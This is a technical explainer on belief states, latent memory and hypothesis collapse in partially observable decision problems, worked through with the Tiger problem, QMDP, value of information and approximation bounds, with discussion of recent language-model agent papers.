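# Explicit beliefs and latent states in AI agents: whether dropping competing hypotheses makes decisions worse

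## What is a belief state, and what can an agent use instead?

Many agents have to act without observing the full state of their world. A mobile robot observes one stretch of corridor at a time, and a language model that operates a software tool receives only the text the tool returns. Such an agent needs a record of what it has done and observed, because the latest observation is rarely enough to decide what to do next. The record can be a belief state, which is a probability distribution over possible states of the world. It can also be a learned vector whose numbers have no stated meaning, or a single best guess that the agent treats as fact. Researchers in control theory and operations research have studied belief states since the 1960s. With the spread of language-model agents, researchers are again asking whether the substitutes that require less computation lose anything important.

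The standard model of the problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) gave an early general treatment. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) covered applications from machine maintenance to internal auditing. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected that literature to planning in artificial intelligence.

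A POMDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and three functions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the payoff. The agent sees the observations but never the state itself, and it tries to maximize its expected reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less than earlier ones.

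### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with a problem small enough to work by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. On each step the agent can open either door or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time and behind the wrong door 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

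Listening doesn't change where the tiger is, so its only use is the information it provides. A POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering actions. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action both affects the world and provides information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

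### How the belief changes

Write b(s) for the probability the agent assigns to state s. After each action and observation the agent computes a new belief in two steps. In the prediction step it works out where the world may have gone as a result of the action:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

In the correction step it multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of what it then observed, and rescales so that the total is 1:

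b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · p(s′) / Σₓ O(o | x, a) · p(x)

In Tiger, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. The prediction step keeps the probability at 0.5, because listening does not move the tiger. The correction step gives 0.85 × 0.5 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 for right, which rescale to 0.85 and 0.15. A second sound from the left gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 for left and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for right, so the probability of left rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the two sounds would have cancelled out and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

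The prediction step is easy to forget because it doesn't change the belief while the agent listens. When the agent opens a door, however, the tiger moves and the belief has to return to 0.5. An agent that skipped prediction would start the next round still 97% sure of the tiger's old location. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) propose attaching a Bayes filter (a program that carries out the two steps above) to a language model. They report that an earlier version of their algorithm left prediction out.

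A second example from Kaelbling and colleagues uses prediction and correction together. A corridor has four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that would hit the end wall stays put. The robot starts with probability one third on each of the three ordinary cells and moves east. Prediction gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. The robot does not see the goal, so correction sets the third cell to zero and rescales the rest to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After the robot moves east again without seeing the goal, the probability of the last cell is 0.736, up from one third at the start, even though the two observations were identical.

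### Why the belief is enough, and in what form

The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that if an agent has computed its current belief correctly, further details about past actions and observations would tell it nothing more about the present state. For example, an agent that has heard "left, left" and one that has heard "left, right, left, left" both hold a belief of 0.97. The second agent's longer history gives it no additional information about where the tiger is now or what the next sound will be.

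An agent can therefore plan over beliefs as in an ordinary, fully visible decision problem whose states are probability distributions. The payoff of an action under belief b is its average payoff, Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a), and the next belief depends only on the current one, the action and the observation. Chattopadhayay and Halder write the result as V*(h) = V*(b(h)), which means that the best value an agent can achieve from history h equals the best it can achieve from the belief that h produces. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves that, with finitely many steps left, this best value is a convex, piecewise linear function of the state probabilities. In Tiger with one action left, it is 10 when the agent knows where the tiger is, and −1 when the probability that the tiger is behind a given door is between 10% and 90%, because listening is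 then the best action.

The theorem assumes that the agent's model is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent rewarded according to its belief seems to earn reward merely for thinking it is in a good state, and that this is harmless only because a correct model makes the belief match the true odds. An agent that took its hearing to be 95% accurate would move to a belief of 0.95 after one sound, when the correct figure is 0.85, and would then plan from the wrong odds. The theorem also guarantees only that some optimal policy uses nothing but the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that a language model which sees only the belief inherits the optimality guarantees of classical planners. Their proof shows only that the model's choices have the same value in the original problem as in the planning problem over beliefs. That value can be low, as it is when a model opens a door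 at a belief of 0.5.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to store a list of probabilities. In Tiger, the agent could keep one integer, d, the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds since the last restart. The probability that the tiger is on the left is then 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)^d), so d carries the same information as the distribution.

The optimal policy needs even less than that. For a game that continues indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, Kaelbling and colleagues show that the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. They draw this rule as a plan graph, in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to the next node. The agent keeps track of its current node and never computes a probability. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises from two to five and the graph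 grows. No one knows a general limit on how large such a graph may have to be.

However, the plan graph is optimal for only one set of payoffs. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door rises from 100 to 1,000, opening at 0.97 has an expected payoff of about −20, so the rule of two is now bad and the agent needs a new graph. An agent that kept the belief could leave it unchanged and redo only the choice of action.

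*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives general conditions under which a substitute for the belief lets an agent decide as well as it could with the full history. The paper defines an "agent state" as anything the agent can update from its previous value, its last action and the new observation. Such a state is sufficient if it can be used to predict the expected reward of each action, and the state's own next value, as accurately as the full history can. Belief states meet these conditions, and in some problems smaller summaries do too, such as in certain machine-repair models and the control of linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

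Keeping only the last few observations is a common shortcut that generally fails. An agent that remembers only the last two sounds cannot distinguish "right, left, left" from "left, left". The correct beliefs are 0.85 and 0.97, respectively, and under the rule of two the agent should listen again after the first sequence but open a door after the second.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that if an agent can update its memory step by step, and that memory fixes the probabilities of the hidden states and of the next observation, then some function recovers the belief from the memory. A memory that only has to support good choices under one reward need not meet these conditions, so it may drop distinctions that never affect the reward, as the plan graph does. This matters for learned memories, since training for reward alone does nothing to make a network retain probabilities that don't affect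 its score.

An agent may also need a substitute because the full list of probabilities can be too large to store or update. It has one entry per state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of separate facts about the world. One of Chattopadhayay and Halder's test problems is a network of six computers, each either vulnerable or hardened, which gives 64 states. Thirty computers would give more than a billion, and in the general case the prediction step takes time proportional to the square of the number of states.

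### Two separate choices

Discussions of agent memory often conflate two separate properties. The first is whether an outside reader can see what the memory holds. An explicit belief is written out in numbers or words, while a latent state is a vector or set of activations that summarises the history but whose meaning is not written out. The second is whether the memory still holds several hypotheses or only one. Both explicit beliefs and latent states can hold several hypotheses or just one.

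| | Several hypotheses | One hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A Bayes filter that outputs "left 0.97, right 0.03" | A written note: "The tiger is behind the left door" |
| **Latent** | A recurrent network whose activations encode a distribution | A vector in which averaging has merged the alternatives |

A recurrent network is a neural network that updates an internal vector with each new observation. Its design doesn't require the vector to encode a probability distribution, so only experiments can show whether it learns to do so in training. The written note is the clearest case of hypothesis collapse, in which an agent replaces several competing hypotheses with one before the evidence has ruled out the others. Kaelbling and colleagues consider using the most probable state as the agent's whole memory, but reject the idea. They write that it may work in some cases, but that an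 agent that doesn't represent its own uncertainty has no basis for deciding when to stop and ask for directions.

An averaged vector may not correspond to any hypothesis. Suppose a robot is nearly sure that it is in the same corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If its memory stores the floor as a single number and averages the two, the result is 5.5, which matches neither floor and is also what it would store if it were torn between the fifth and the sixth. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *LAMB* that pooling hypotheses into one vector blends them into "ambiguous mean states". Their own latent system keeps several separate vectors, each with a weight.

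However, averaging does not always destroy the alternatives. If "left" has the code (1, 0) and "right" has the code (0, 1), their weighted average is (0.97, 0.03), which is the belief itself. How much averaging loses depends on whether the code keeps the hypotheses distinct, so knowing that an agent's memory is a single vector is not enough to tell which column of the table it belongs in.

Some real systems also fit no single cell. A note that reads "left or right, probably left" holds two hypotheses but gives only a rough idea of their weights. Other designs are called belief states but don't hold a distribution. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a text record of the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions available and a few saved observations. *PABU* notes that this is not a probabilistic estimate of the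 hidden state. The record is explicit and may be very useful, but it doesn't show how likely the tiger is to be on the left.

Whether an agent keeps competing hypotheses can depend on which component is examined. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe a setting of their system in which the filter computes the full distribution but passes only the most likely state to the language model, which picks the action. The system as a whole holds every hypothesis, but the quality of its decisions depends on the language model, which receives only one.

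Researchers disagree about where an agent should sit in this table, more about the rows than the columns. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) want an explicit distribution in the software layer that decides which model or tool to call next, and would leave the underlying language models as they are. They concede that decision making in general needs no explicit belief, and that simple prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks. Their case is for settings where some mistakes are far worse than others and gathering information uses resources. They would measure success by fewer redundant tool calls and fewer unsafe actions at a given level of risk. Chattopadhayay and Halder put more weight on auditing, since an operator can inspect the full distribution behind every decision. They also want an agent to act the same way after any two histories that lead to the same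 belief, which a language model reading a raw transcript may not do.

In favor of latent states, Ding and colleagues argue that a belief kept as text can lose evidence or drop plausible alternatives when it is repeatedly rewritten, and that generating the text takes time. They measure success by whether the agent finishes more tasks with a shorter input. Sinha and Mahajan raise the more basic problem that computing a belief requires a model of the world, which an agent that is still learning does not have. By their standard, a learned memory succeeds if it comes close to the best achievable reward without a model, even if no auditor could interpret it. So both sides can easily succeed by their own measures in the same experiment.

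### Calibration and the Brier score

Two measures of the probabilities themselves, as opposed to the decisions, recur in this literature. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: if an agent says "85% left" on a hundred occasions, the tiger should be on the left in about 85 of them. The Brier score grades one distribution against what turned out to be true, by adding up the squared errors over all the states, and lower is better. If the agent holds 0.85 for left and 0.15 for right and the tiger is on the left, the score is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, whereas if the tiger is on the right it is 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.445. (Some authors count only one of the two terms when there are two outcomes, which halves every figure.)

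Two calibrated agents can have different scores. An agent that never listens and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the tiger is on the left half the time, but it scores 0.5 in every round. An agent that listens once and reports 85% for the side it heard is also calibrated, and its score averages 0.255. If that agent rounds its 85% up to certainty, it scores 0 in 85% of rounds and 2 in the rest, an average of 0.30. It still names the same door, but it is no longer calibrated, because it is right only 85% of the time when it reports certainty.

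## When does acting on a single hypothesis lose value, and how much?

The Tiger problem is small enough to put an exact price on hypothesis collapse. Take a version that ends as soon as the agent opens a door, with no discounting. The payoffs are as before: 10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger's door and −1 for each listen, with hearing that is 85% accurate. If the agent gives probability p to the tiger being behind one door and opens the other, its expected payoff is

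10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

An agent that collapses its belief after one sound treats the side the sound seemed to come from as fact and opens the opposite door. At p = 0.85, opening that door has an expected value of −6.5, and including the listen brings the total to −7.5.

If the agent waits until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, p is 0.970 and opening is worth 6.68. Each pair of sounds agrees with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, which gives the agent its lead of two. Otherwise the two sounds cancel and its belief returns to where it started. The agent therefore needs 1 / 0.745 = 1.34 pairs on average, or 2.68 sounds. Subtracting one point per sound leaves a total of about +4.0.

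Each sound moves the count toward the true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. If the agent stops when one side leads by k, the final count favors the true side by k with probability p and the other side by k otherwise, for an average of k(2p − 1) toward the true side. The expected number of sounds is therefore k(2p − 1) / 0.7.

| Lead before opening | Probability of the safe door | Payoff of opening | Average sounds | Total |
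|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 1.00 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 2.68 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.40 | 4.24 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 9.89 | 5.70 | +4.2 |

Waiting for a lead of three is best, scoring 12.7 points more than collapsing to one hypothesis after a single sound. In the repeated game, the optimal lead is two, because time spent listening also delays the next round. Counting the opening as a step, a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per step in that game, and a lead of three earns about 0.99.

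Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, suggest the same. Two of their agents opened a door on the first turn in all 40 games, relying on a single sound. They found the safe door 32 times and averaged −12.00. (The expected average is −6.5, but opening the tiger's door one more time lowers a 40-game average by 2.75.) An agent that received the exact belief listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, found the safe door 38 times and averaged 3.06. However, the two 95% confidence intervals overlap, and in a separate run of 25 games the agent with the exact belief averaged −9.23. Forty games are too few to measure the gain when one rare outcome loses 100 points, so the arithmetic gives a better estimate of its size.

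### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain in decision quality from learning something before choosing. The simplest case is perfect information, where the agent learns the true state:

VPI(b) = Σₛ b(s) · maxₐ R(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a)

The first term is the average payoff if the agent can pick the best action for each state. The second is the payoff of the best single action under the belief. If the agent has to open a door now, perfect information is worth 10 − (−45) = 55 points before any sound and 16.5 after one. It is worth 3.3 points at a lead of two and 0.6 at a lead of three.

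The agent should stop listening and open at a lead of three, because even learning the truth for certain would add less than the 1 that each listen subtracts. At a lead of two, it should keep listening, because opening has an expected value of 6.68, while listening until the lead is three has an expected value of 7.84 after the listening penalties.

For an imperfect signal such as a sound, the agent averages over what it might observe:

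VOI(b) = Σₒ P(o | b) · maxₐ Σₛ b(s | o) · R(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a)

Here b(s | o) is the belief after observing o. This formula can mislead an agent that looks only one observation ahead. Suppose the agent has heard one sound and calculates the value of hearing exactly one more. With probability 0.745 the second sound agrees with the first, and opening is then worth 6.68. With probability 0.255 it disagrees, the belief returns to 0.5, and opening is worth −45. The average is −6.5, the same as the value of opening now. The second sound is worth nothing by itself, because neither result gives the agent a reason to prefer the other door.

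Yet being able to keep listening is worth 12.7 points at that moment, after subtracting the penalty for each sound. The gain comes from being able to listen again when sounds conflict, instead of guessing blindly. An agent can therefore hold a perfectly accurate belief, calculate the value of the next observation correctly, and still open the door too early.

### When collapse is costly

The loss in Tiger depends heavily on how unequal the stakes are. The table below changes only the penalty for opening the tiger's door.

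| Penalty | Open after one sound | Best rule | Loss from collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6.0 | Lead of two, +6.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | −7.5 | Lead of three, +5.2 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | −142.5 | Lead of four, +3.3 | 145.8 |

The belief after one sound is 0.85 in every row. An agent whose memory contains only "the tiger is on the left" cannot tell these cases apart, even if it knows the penalty, because the right amount of listening depends on both the penalty and the probability. (All the totals are averages. An agent judged by CVaR, its average result in the worst cases, may want a larger lead still.)

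Unequal stakes matter only if the agent has an alternative to acting on its best guess. If an agent hears one sound without penalty and must then open a door, opening the door away from the sound has an expected payoff of −6.5 and opening the other has one of −83.5. The most likely hypothesis therefore leads to the best available action, and the agent loses nothing by dropping the other hypothesis. If the agent may also walk away for a payoff of zero, dropping that hypothesis lowers its expected payoff by 6.5. If it may keep listening, the loss is 12.7. The option to gather information is therefore one of the main reasons a full belief is valuable.

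The loss also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose the tiger is replaced by a locked door, and an agent that tries it loses 1 point but can then open the other door for 10. Guessing without listening is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, while listening once before guessing is worth 8.85. Acting on one hypothesis is the best policy here because an agent that guesses wrong loses only 1 point and can still open the right door.

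This holds only if the agent can recover the hypothesis it set aside. An agent that has recorded "the left door is the open one" as a fact, with no alternative, may keep trying the left door when it is locked. A Bayes filter has the same problem if it rounds 0.85 up to 1. When the next sound comes from the other side, the update gives (0.15 × 1) / (0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0) = 1, and further sounds can't change the result. Choosing an action that suits one hypothesis is often harmless, but deleting the others from memory makes every later decision depend on the hypothesis that was kept.

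### Unknowns that depend on each other

An agent can also lose value without settling on a single state, if it doesn't keep track of how its uncertainties are connected. Ding and colleagues explain a design choice in their latent memory system with the example of a mug that is equally likely to be in a cabinet or a sink. Suppose the agent stores two separate facts, that the mug has a 50% chance of being in the cabinet and that it has a 50% chance of being in the sink. If the agent treats these as independent, it gives a 25% probability to the mug being in both places and 25% to its being in neither. A joint distribution gives 50% to each real possibility and zero to the impossible ones.

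Both versions assign the same probabilities to the individual facts, so a calibration check on those facts would not distinguish them, but they can lead the agent to act differently. Suppose finding the mug earns 10 points and each search loses 6 points. If the agent finds the cabinet empty, the joint distribution raises the probability that the mug is in the sink to 100%, so a second search is worth 4 points. With the separate facts, that probability stays at 50%, so a second search appears to be worth −1 and the agent gives up. It would not even start searching, because the first search also appears to be worth −1. With the joint distribution, the whole search is worth +1.

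An agent that rounds each fact separately to its most likely value can end up with a state that matches none of its hypotheses. If a mug is equally likely to be in the cabinet, the sink or the dishwasher, the probability that it is not in any given one of them is two thirds. The agent will therefore conclude that the mug is in none of the three places.

However, a strong dependence doesn't always matter for decisions. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2013) describes two parts stamped by the same machine. If the machine has a certain fault, both parts are likely to be defective, so the condition of one part is good evidence about the other. But if the factory decides what to do with each part separately, it can ignore this connection without losing anything.

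Suppose there is a 10% chance that the machine is faulty. If it is, both parts are defective; otherwise, both are good. Selling a good part earns 1 and selling a defective one loses 5, so selling a part earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Knowing that the parts fail together doesn't change this average.

Now suppose the factory installs both parts in one machine, the second as a backup for the first. The machine earns 1 if at least one part works and loses 50 if both fail. The true probability of a double failure is 10%, so the machine is worth −4.1. A factory that treats the parts as independent calculates a 1% probability of double failure and a value of +0.49, so it sells a machine it should have scrapped. The same error in belief that made no difference in the first case now lowers the factory's expected payoff by 4.1.

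### When collapse costs nothing

Perfect information has no value exactly when one action is best in every state that still has positive probability. In that case, the agent can act as if any one of the remaining hypotheses were true and do as well as an agent that uses the full distribution. If a robot is unsure whether a mug is in the kitchen sink or the kitchen cabinet, it can go to the kitchen without deciding between them.

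In a task with several steps, acting on a single hypothesis is guaranteed to lose no value only if one plan for the rest of the task is best under every live hypothesis. It isn't enough for the same next action to be best under each. Suppose a sign in the hall gives the mug's exact location, and reading it takes 1 point off the agent's score. An agent that knew where the mug was would walk straight to the kitchen under either hypothesis. But if a wrong search in the kitchen loses many points, an agent that doesn't know the location does better to read the sign before leaving the hall.

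There is also an important family of problems in which the hypotheses call for different actions and the agent can still act on one estimate. Control theorists call the property certainty equivalence. The standard case has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The state x changes and produces observations y according to

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ,  yₜ = C·xₜ + vₜ

where u is the control and w and v are Gaussian noise. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the control. The optimal control is uₜ = −Kₜ·x̂ₜ, in which x̂ₜ is the mean of the belief and Kₜ is the same matrix the agent would use if it could see the state.

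A single correction shows why. An agent believes that its position has mean m and variance σ². It moves by u and pays the square of its final distance from zero. Its expected cost is

E[(x + u)²] = (m + u)² + σ²

The best move is u = −m, whatever the variance. If the agent believes it is at 4, it should move back by 4 whether its standard deviation is 1 or 10. The larger standard deviation raises its expected loss from 1 to 100, but no move can prevent that. In the full problem, the agent's moves also don't affect how uncertain it will be later, so it never has a reason to take a detour for information. The agent still needs the variance to decide how much weight to give each new observation, but it can calculate the variance in advance from the model because it doesn't depend on what the agent observes.

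The single estimate has to be the mean. For a Gaussian, the mean is also the most likely value, but in other distributions the two can be far apart. Suppose the position is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. An agent that corrects for the most likely value doesn't move, and its average squared error is 40. If it corrects for the mean of 4 instead, the average is 24. Certainty equivalence also fails if errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. If overshooting the target damages the equipment, the agent should aim short of it, and by more when it is less certain of its position.

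### Acting on the most likely state, voting and QMDP

Planning over full beliefs often takes too much computation, so researchers have long used shortcuts that first solve the problem as if the agent could always see the state. In that solution, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with the state visible. An agent can compute these values without considering its uncertainty about the state, and use its belief only when it chooses an action.

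The simplest shortcut is to find the most likely state and take the best action for it. In Tiger, the agent then opens a door as soon as one side is more likely to hide the tiger, for an expected total reward of −7.5. Chattopadhayay and Halder did not run their planned test of this rule, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from showing the model the other probabilities.

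Voting uses more of the belief. Each state counts as a vote for its own best action, weighted by its probability, and the agent takes the action with the largest total:

a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) · [a is the best action in s]

Voting can work better than acting on the most likely state. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.4 to a location where it should turn left, and 0.3 to each of two locations where it should turn right. If it acts on the most likely location, it turns left, but if it uses voting, it turns right, which has a total of 0.6. Voting ignores the stakes, so a large disaster counts for no more than a small inconvenience. In Tiger, listening also gets no votes, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, and voting leads to the same −7.5.

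QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995, does take the stakes into account. It averages the values of the actions instead of counting votes:

a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

QMDP keeps its full belief and updates it correctly, but it plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. In the one-door version of Tiger, opening the safe door has a Q value of 10 and opening the tiger's door has a Q value of −100. Listening has a Q value of 9 in both states, because the agent loses 1 point and would then gain 10 if it knew where the tiger was. QMDP therefore opens a door only when 110p − 100 exceeds 9, where p is the probability that the door is safe, so p must be above 0.991. A lead of two gives 0.970 and a lead of three gives 0.9945, so QMDP waits for a lead of three, which is the best rule, and earns +5.2.

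QMDP also gives the optimal rule for the repeated game. Every action in that game leads to an equally good future once the state is visible, so QMDP compares only the immediate payoffs. It opens a door when 110p − 100 exceeds −1, that is, when p exceeds 0.9, which requires a lead of two.

QMDP succeeds here without assigning any value to the information in the sounds. It selects listening because this carries a small penalty while the agent waits for the truth to be revealed, as the plan assumes it will be. The sounds happen to provide real information in the meantime. If the agent can also sit still for a penalty of 0.5, QMDP gives that action a value of 9.5, which is higher than the value it gives listening. The agent then sits still, learns nothing, and faces the same choice with the same belief on every later step.

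The same thing happens when the agent has to travel to get information. Suppose it can't hear the tiger, but a sign two steps away shows the tiger's location with certainty. A passage lies between the doors and the sign, and each step loses 1 point. The best plan is to walk to the sign, read it, walk back and open the safe door, which scores 10 − 4 = 6. At the doors, a QMDP agent values opening either door at −45 and stepping into the passage at 8, so it steps into the passage. There, it values continuing to the sign at 7 and going back at 9, because it assumes it will learn the tiger's location after either move. It returns to the doors with its belief unchanged and repeats the loop indefinitely, losing 1 point per step. After 45 steps, it has lost as many points as it would lose on average by opening a door at random.

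| Rule | One-door Tiger | Sign at the end of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | −7.5 | −45 |
| Voting | −7.5 | −45 |
| QMDP | +5.2 | Never opens a door |
| Planning over beliefs | +5.2 | +6 |

(For the first two rules, the Tiger figures assume that the agent listens once to break the initial tie, and the sign figures that it breaks the tie by opening either door.)

In the second task, QMDP keeps every hypothesis and its belief is correct at every step, but it still fails because its planning leaves out what the agent could learn. A poor score from an agent with a full belief is therefore not enough to show that the belief was useless. We also can't conclude from a good score in Tiger that the agent can plan to gather information.

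### Bounding the loss by the error in the belief

It would be convenient to measure how wrong a belief is and deduce how much value the agent can lose. For a single decision, a short argument gives such a bound. Let b be the correct belief and b̂ the agent's belief. Write ‖b − b̂‖₁ for the distance between them, the sum over all states of the absolute difference in probability. Let a be the best action under b and a′ the action the agent chooses because it is best under b̂. The agent loses

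Σₛ b(s) · [R(s, a) − R(s, a′)]

If b̂ replaces b in this sum, the result is zero or negative, because a′ is best under b̂. The loss therefore can't exceed the difference between the two sums, which is at most (Rmax − Rmin) · ‖b − b̂‖₁.

In Tiger with one action left, listening is worth −1. Rounding a belief of 0.85 to certainty moves it by 0.30, so the bound on the loss is 33 points. The actual loss is 5.5, because the agent opens a door, worth −6.5 on average, when it should listen. Rounding a belief of 0.970 to certainty moves it by 0.06, so the bound is 6.6 points. The actual loss is zero, because the agent should open the same door either way.

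The guarantees become much weaker over many steps because errors in the belief carry over into later updates. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (McAllester and Singh, 2013) analyzes an agent that simplifies its belief after every update. One such simplification is to store a separate probability for each fact, as in the mug example, which takes one number per fact instead of one per state.

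Their Theorem 3 applies to any POMDP. The agent starts from a known state, and each simplification, including the first, changes the belief by at most ε in the distance defined above. Then for every t ≥ 0,

E |V(h) − V*(h)| ≤ δ + 12·ε·Rmax / (1 − γ)³ + 12·ε·Rmax·t / (1 − γ)²

Here h is a history of t steps produced by running the agent, and the expectation is over such histories. V(h) is the value the agent obtains after h, V*(h) is the best achievable value, and γ is the discount factor. Rmax bounds the rewards, and δ is the planner's own error, which more computation can reduce.

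For Tiger, with Rmax = 100 and γ = 0.95, the middle term is 9.6 million times ε. Tiger's rewards range from −100 to 10, so total values can differ by at most 110 / 0.05 = 2,200, and the theorem is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0002. Rounding 0.85 to certainty gives an ε of at least 0.3, at which the theorem's limit on the loss is about 2.9 million points. The last term adds another 480,000 times ε with each step.

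McAllester and Singh's Theorem 2 removes the growth over time, but needs a further condition. The world must mix, meaning that whichever two states it might be in, any action leads to next-state distributions that overlap by at least some amount η. Old errors then fade as the world changes. The bound becomes

E |V(h) − V*(h)| ≤ δ + 3·Rmax / (1 − γ)² · √(2ε/η)

In this theorem, ε limits how much each simplification adds to the KL divergence, a different measure of the gap between the true belief and the approximation. Tiger doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because listening doesn't move the tiger, so η is zero. The theorem also doesn't cover complete collapse, because the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the agent gives zero probability to a state that is still possible.

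A guarantee for a different shortcut shows how much of the bound's looseness comes from repeatedly simplifying the belief. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) analyzes a planner that computes values only at a sample of beliefs but keeps its current belief exact, so it carries no belief errors forward. If every possible belief is within δ_B of a sampled one, the error in the planner's values is at most (Rmax − Rmin)·δ_B / (1 − γ)². With Tiger's rewards and discount factor, that is 44,000 times δ_B, about 200 times smaller than the corresponding figure in McAllester and Singh's Theorem 3, although the two distances measure different things.

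A recent result for language-model agents looks simpler than these, but depends on a demanding assumption. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, studies agents that choose among very large numbers of tools. His Theorem 5.1 adds to the agent's other losses a term C·ε_b, where ε_b is the largest distance between the agent's belief and the true one at any step, and

C = L_r / (1 − γ) + γ·Rmax·L_P / (1 − γ)²

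L_r and L_P limit how quickly the expected reward and the distribution over next beliefs can change as the current belief changes. The theorem requires both to be finite.

In Tiger, L_P is not finite. After listening, an agent that starts at 0.85 moves to either 0.970 or 0.5, while one that starts at 0.86 moves to either 0.972 or 0.520. The two sets of next beliefs have no point in common, so by the theorem's measure they are as far apart as two distributions can be, and they stay that far apart as the starting beliefs move closer together. Majumdar describes the finiteness condition as standard regularity and concludes that an imperfect belief lowers value only by an additive term proportional to its error. That conclusion doesn't follow even for a problem as simple as Tiger, although a measure that treated 0.970 and 0.972 as close might repair the argument.

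Poupart and Boutilier object to this approach, calling McAllester and Singh's bounds "unlikely to be useful in practice" because the bounds assume the worst decision problem compatible with a given error in the belief. They start instead from the plans available to the agent. Each plan has a payoff for each state, and the best plan under a belief is the one with the highest average payoff, weighted by that belief. Simplifying the belief loses value only if it causes the agent to switch plans. For each plan, their method therefore finds the other plans a simplification could make the agent choose, and calculates an upper bound on the loss from each switch.

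In Tiger with one action left, the plans are to listen or to open one of the doors. Rounding a belief of 0.970 to certainty does not change the chosen plan. Rounding 0.85 changes it from listening to opening, which loses exactly 5.5. The loss is largest for a belief just above 0.5, where the same change loses almost 44. The method requires solving the POMDP, and in the worst case its additional computation grows with the square of the time taken to solve it. It is therefore better suited to a factory controller that will follow one policy for years than to an agent that meets each task only once.

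## When is a limited reasoner right to drop hypotheses?

An agent that faces an unfamiliar task may not have time to maintain a full belief, let alone plan with one. With K yes-or-no unknowns there are 2^K possible states, and the work in a general prediction step grows with the square of that number. With thirty unknowns, one update takes about 1.15 × 10^18 operations, which would take 36 years on a computer performing a billion operations per second. Each additional unknown quadruples the time. An agent that drops nearly all of these hypotheses and acts today will do better than one still working on its first update.

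### How hard exact planning is

Choosing actions is harder than updating the belief. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that if the agent can see the state, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They also showed that if the state is hidden and the task has a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. If the state is hidden and the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

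Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. Some of these results are unconditional, while others assume that complexity classes such as P and NP are different. Considering only policies with a short description helps somewhat. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best of these is complete for NP^PP, a class inside PSPACE, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for that class either.

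These results measure problem size by the full description, which normally lists every state. A problem with thirty unknowns has a much shorter description, but a running time polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the number of unknowns. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

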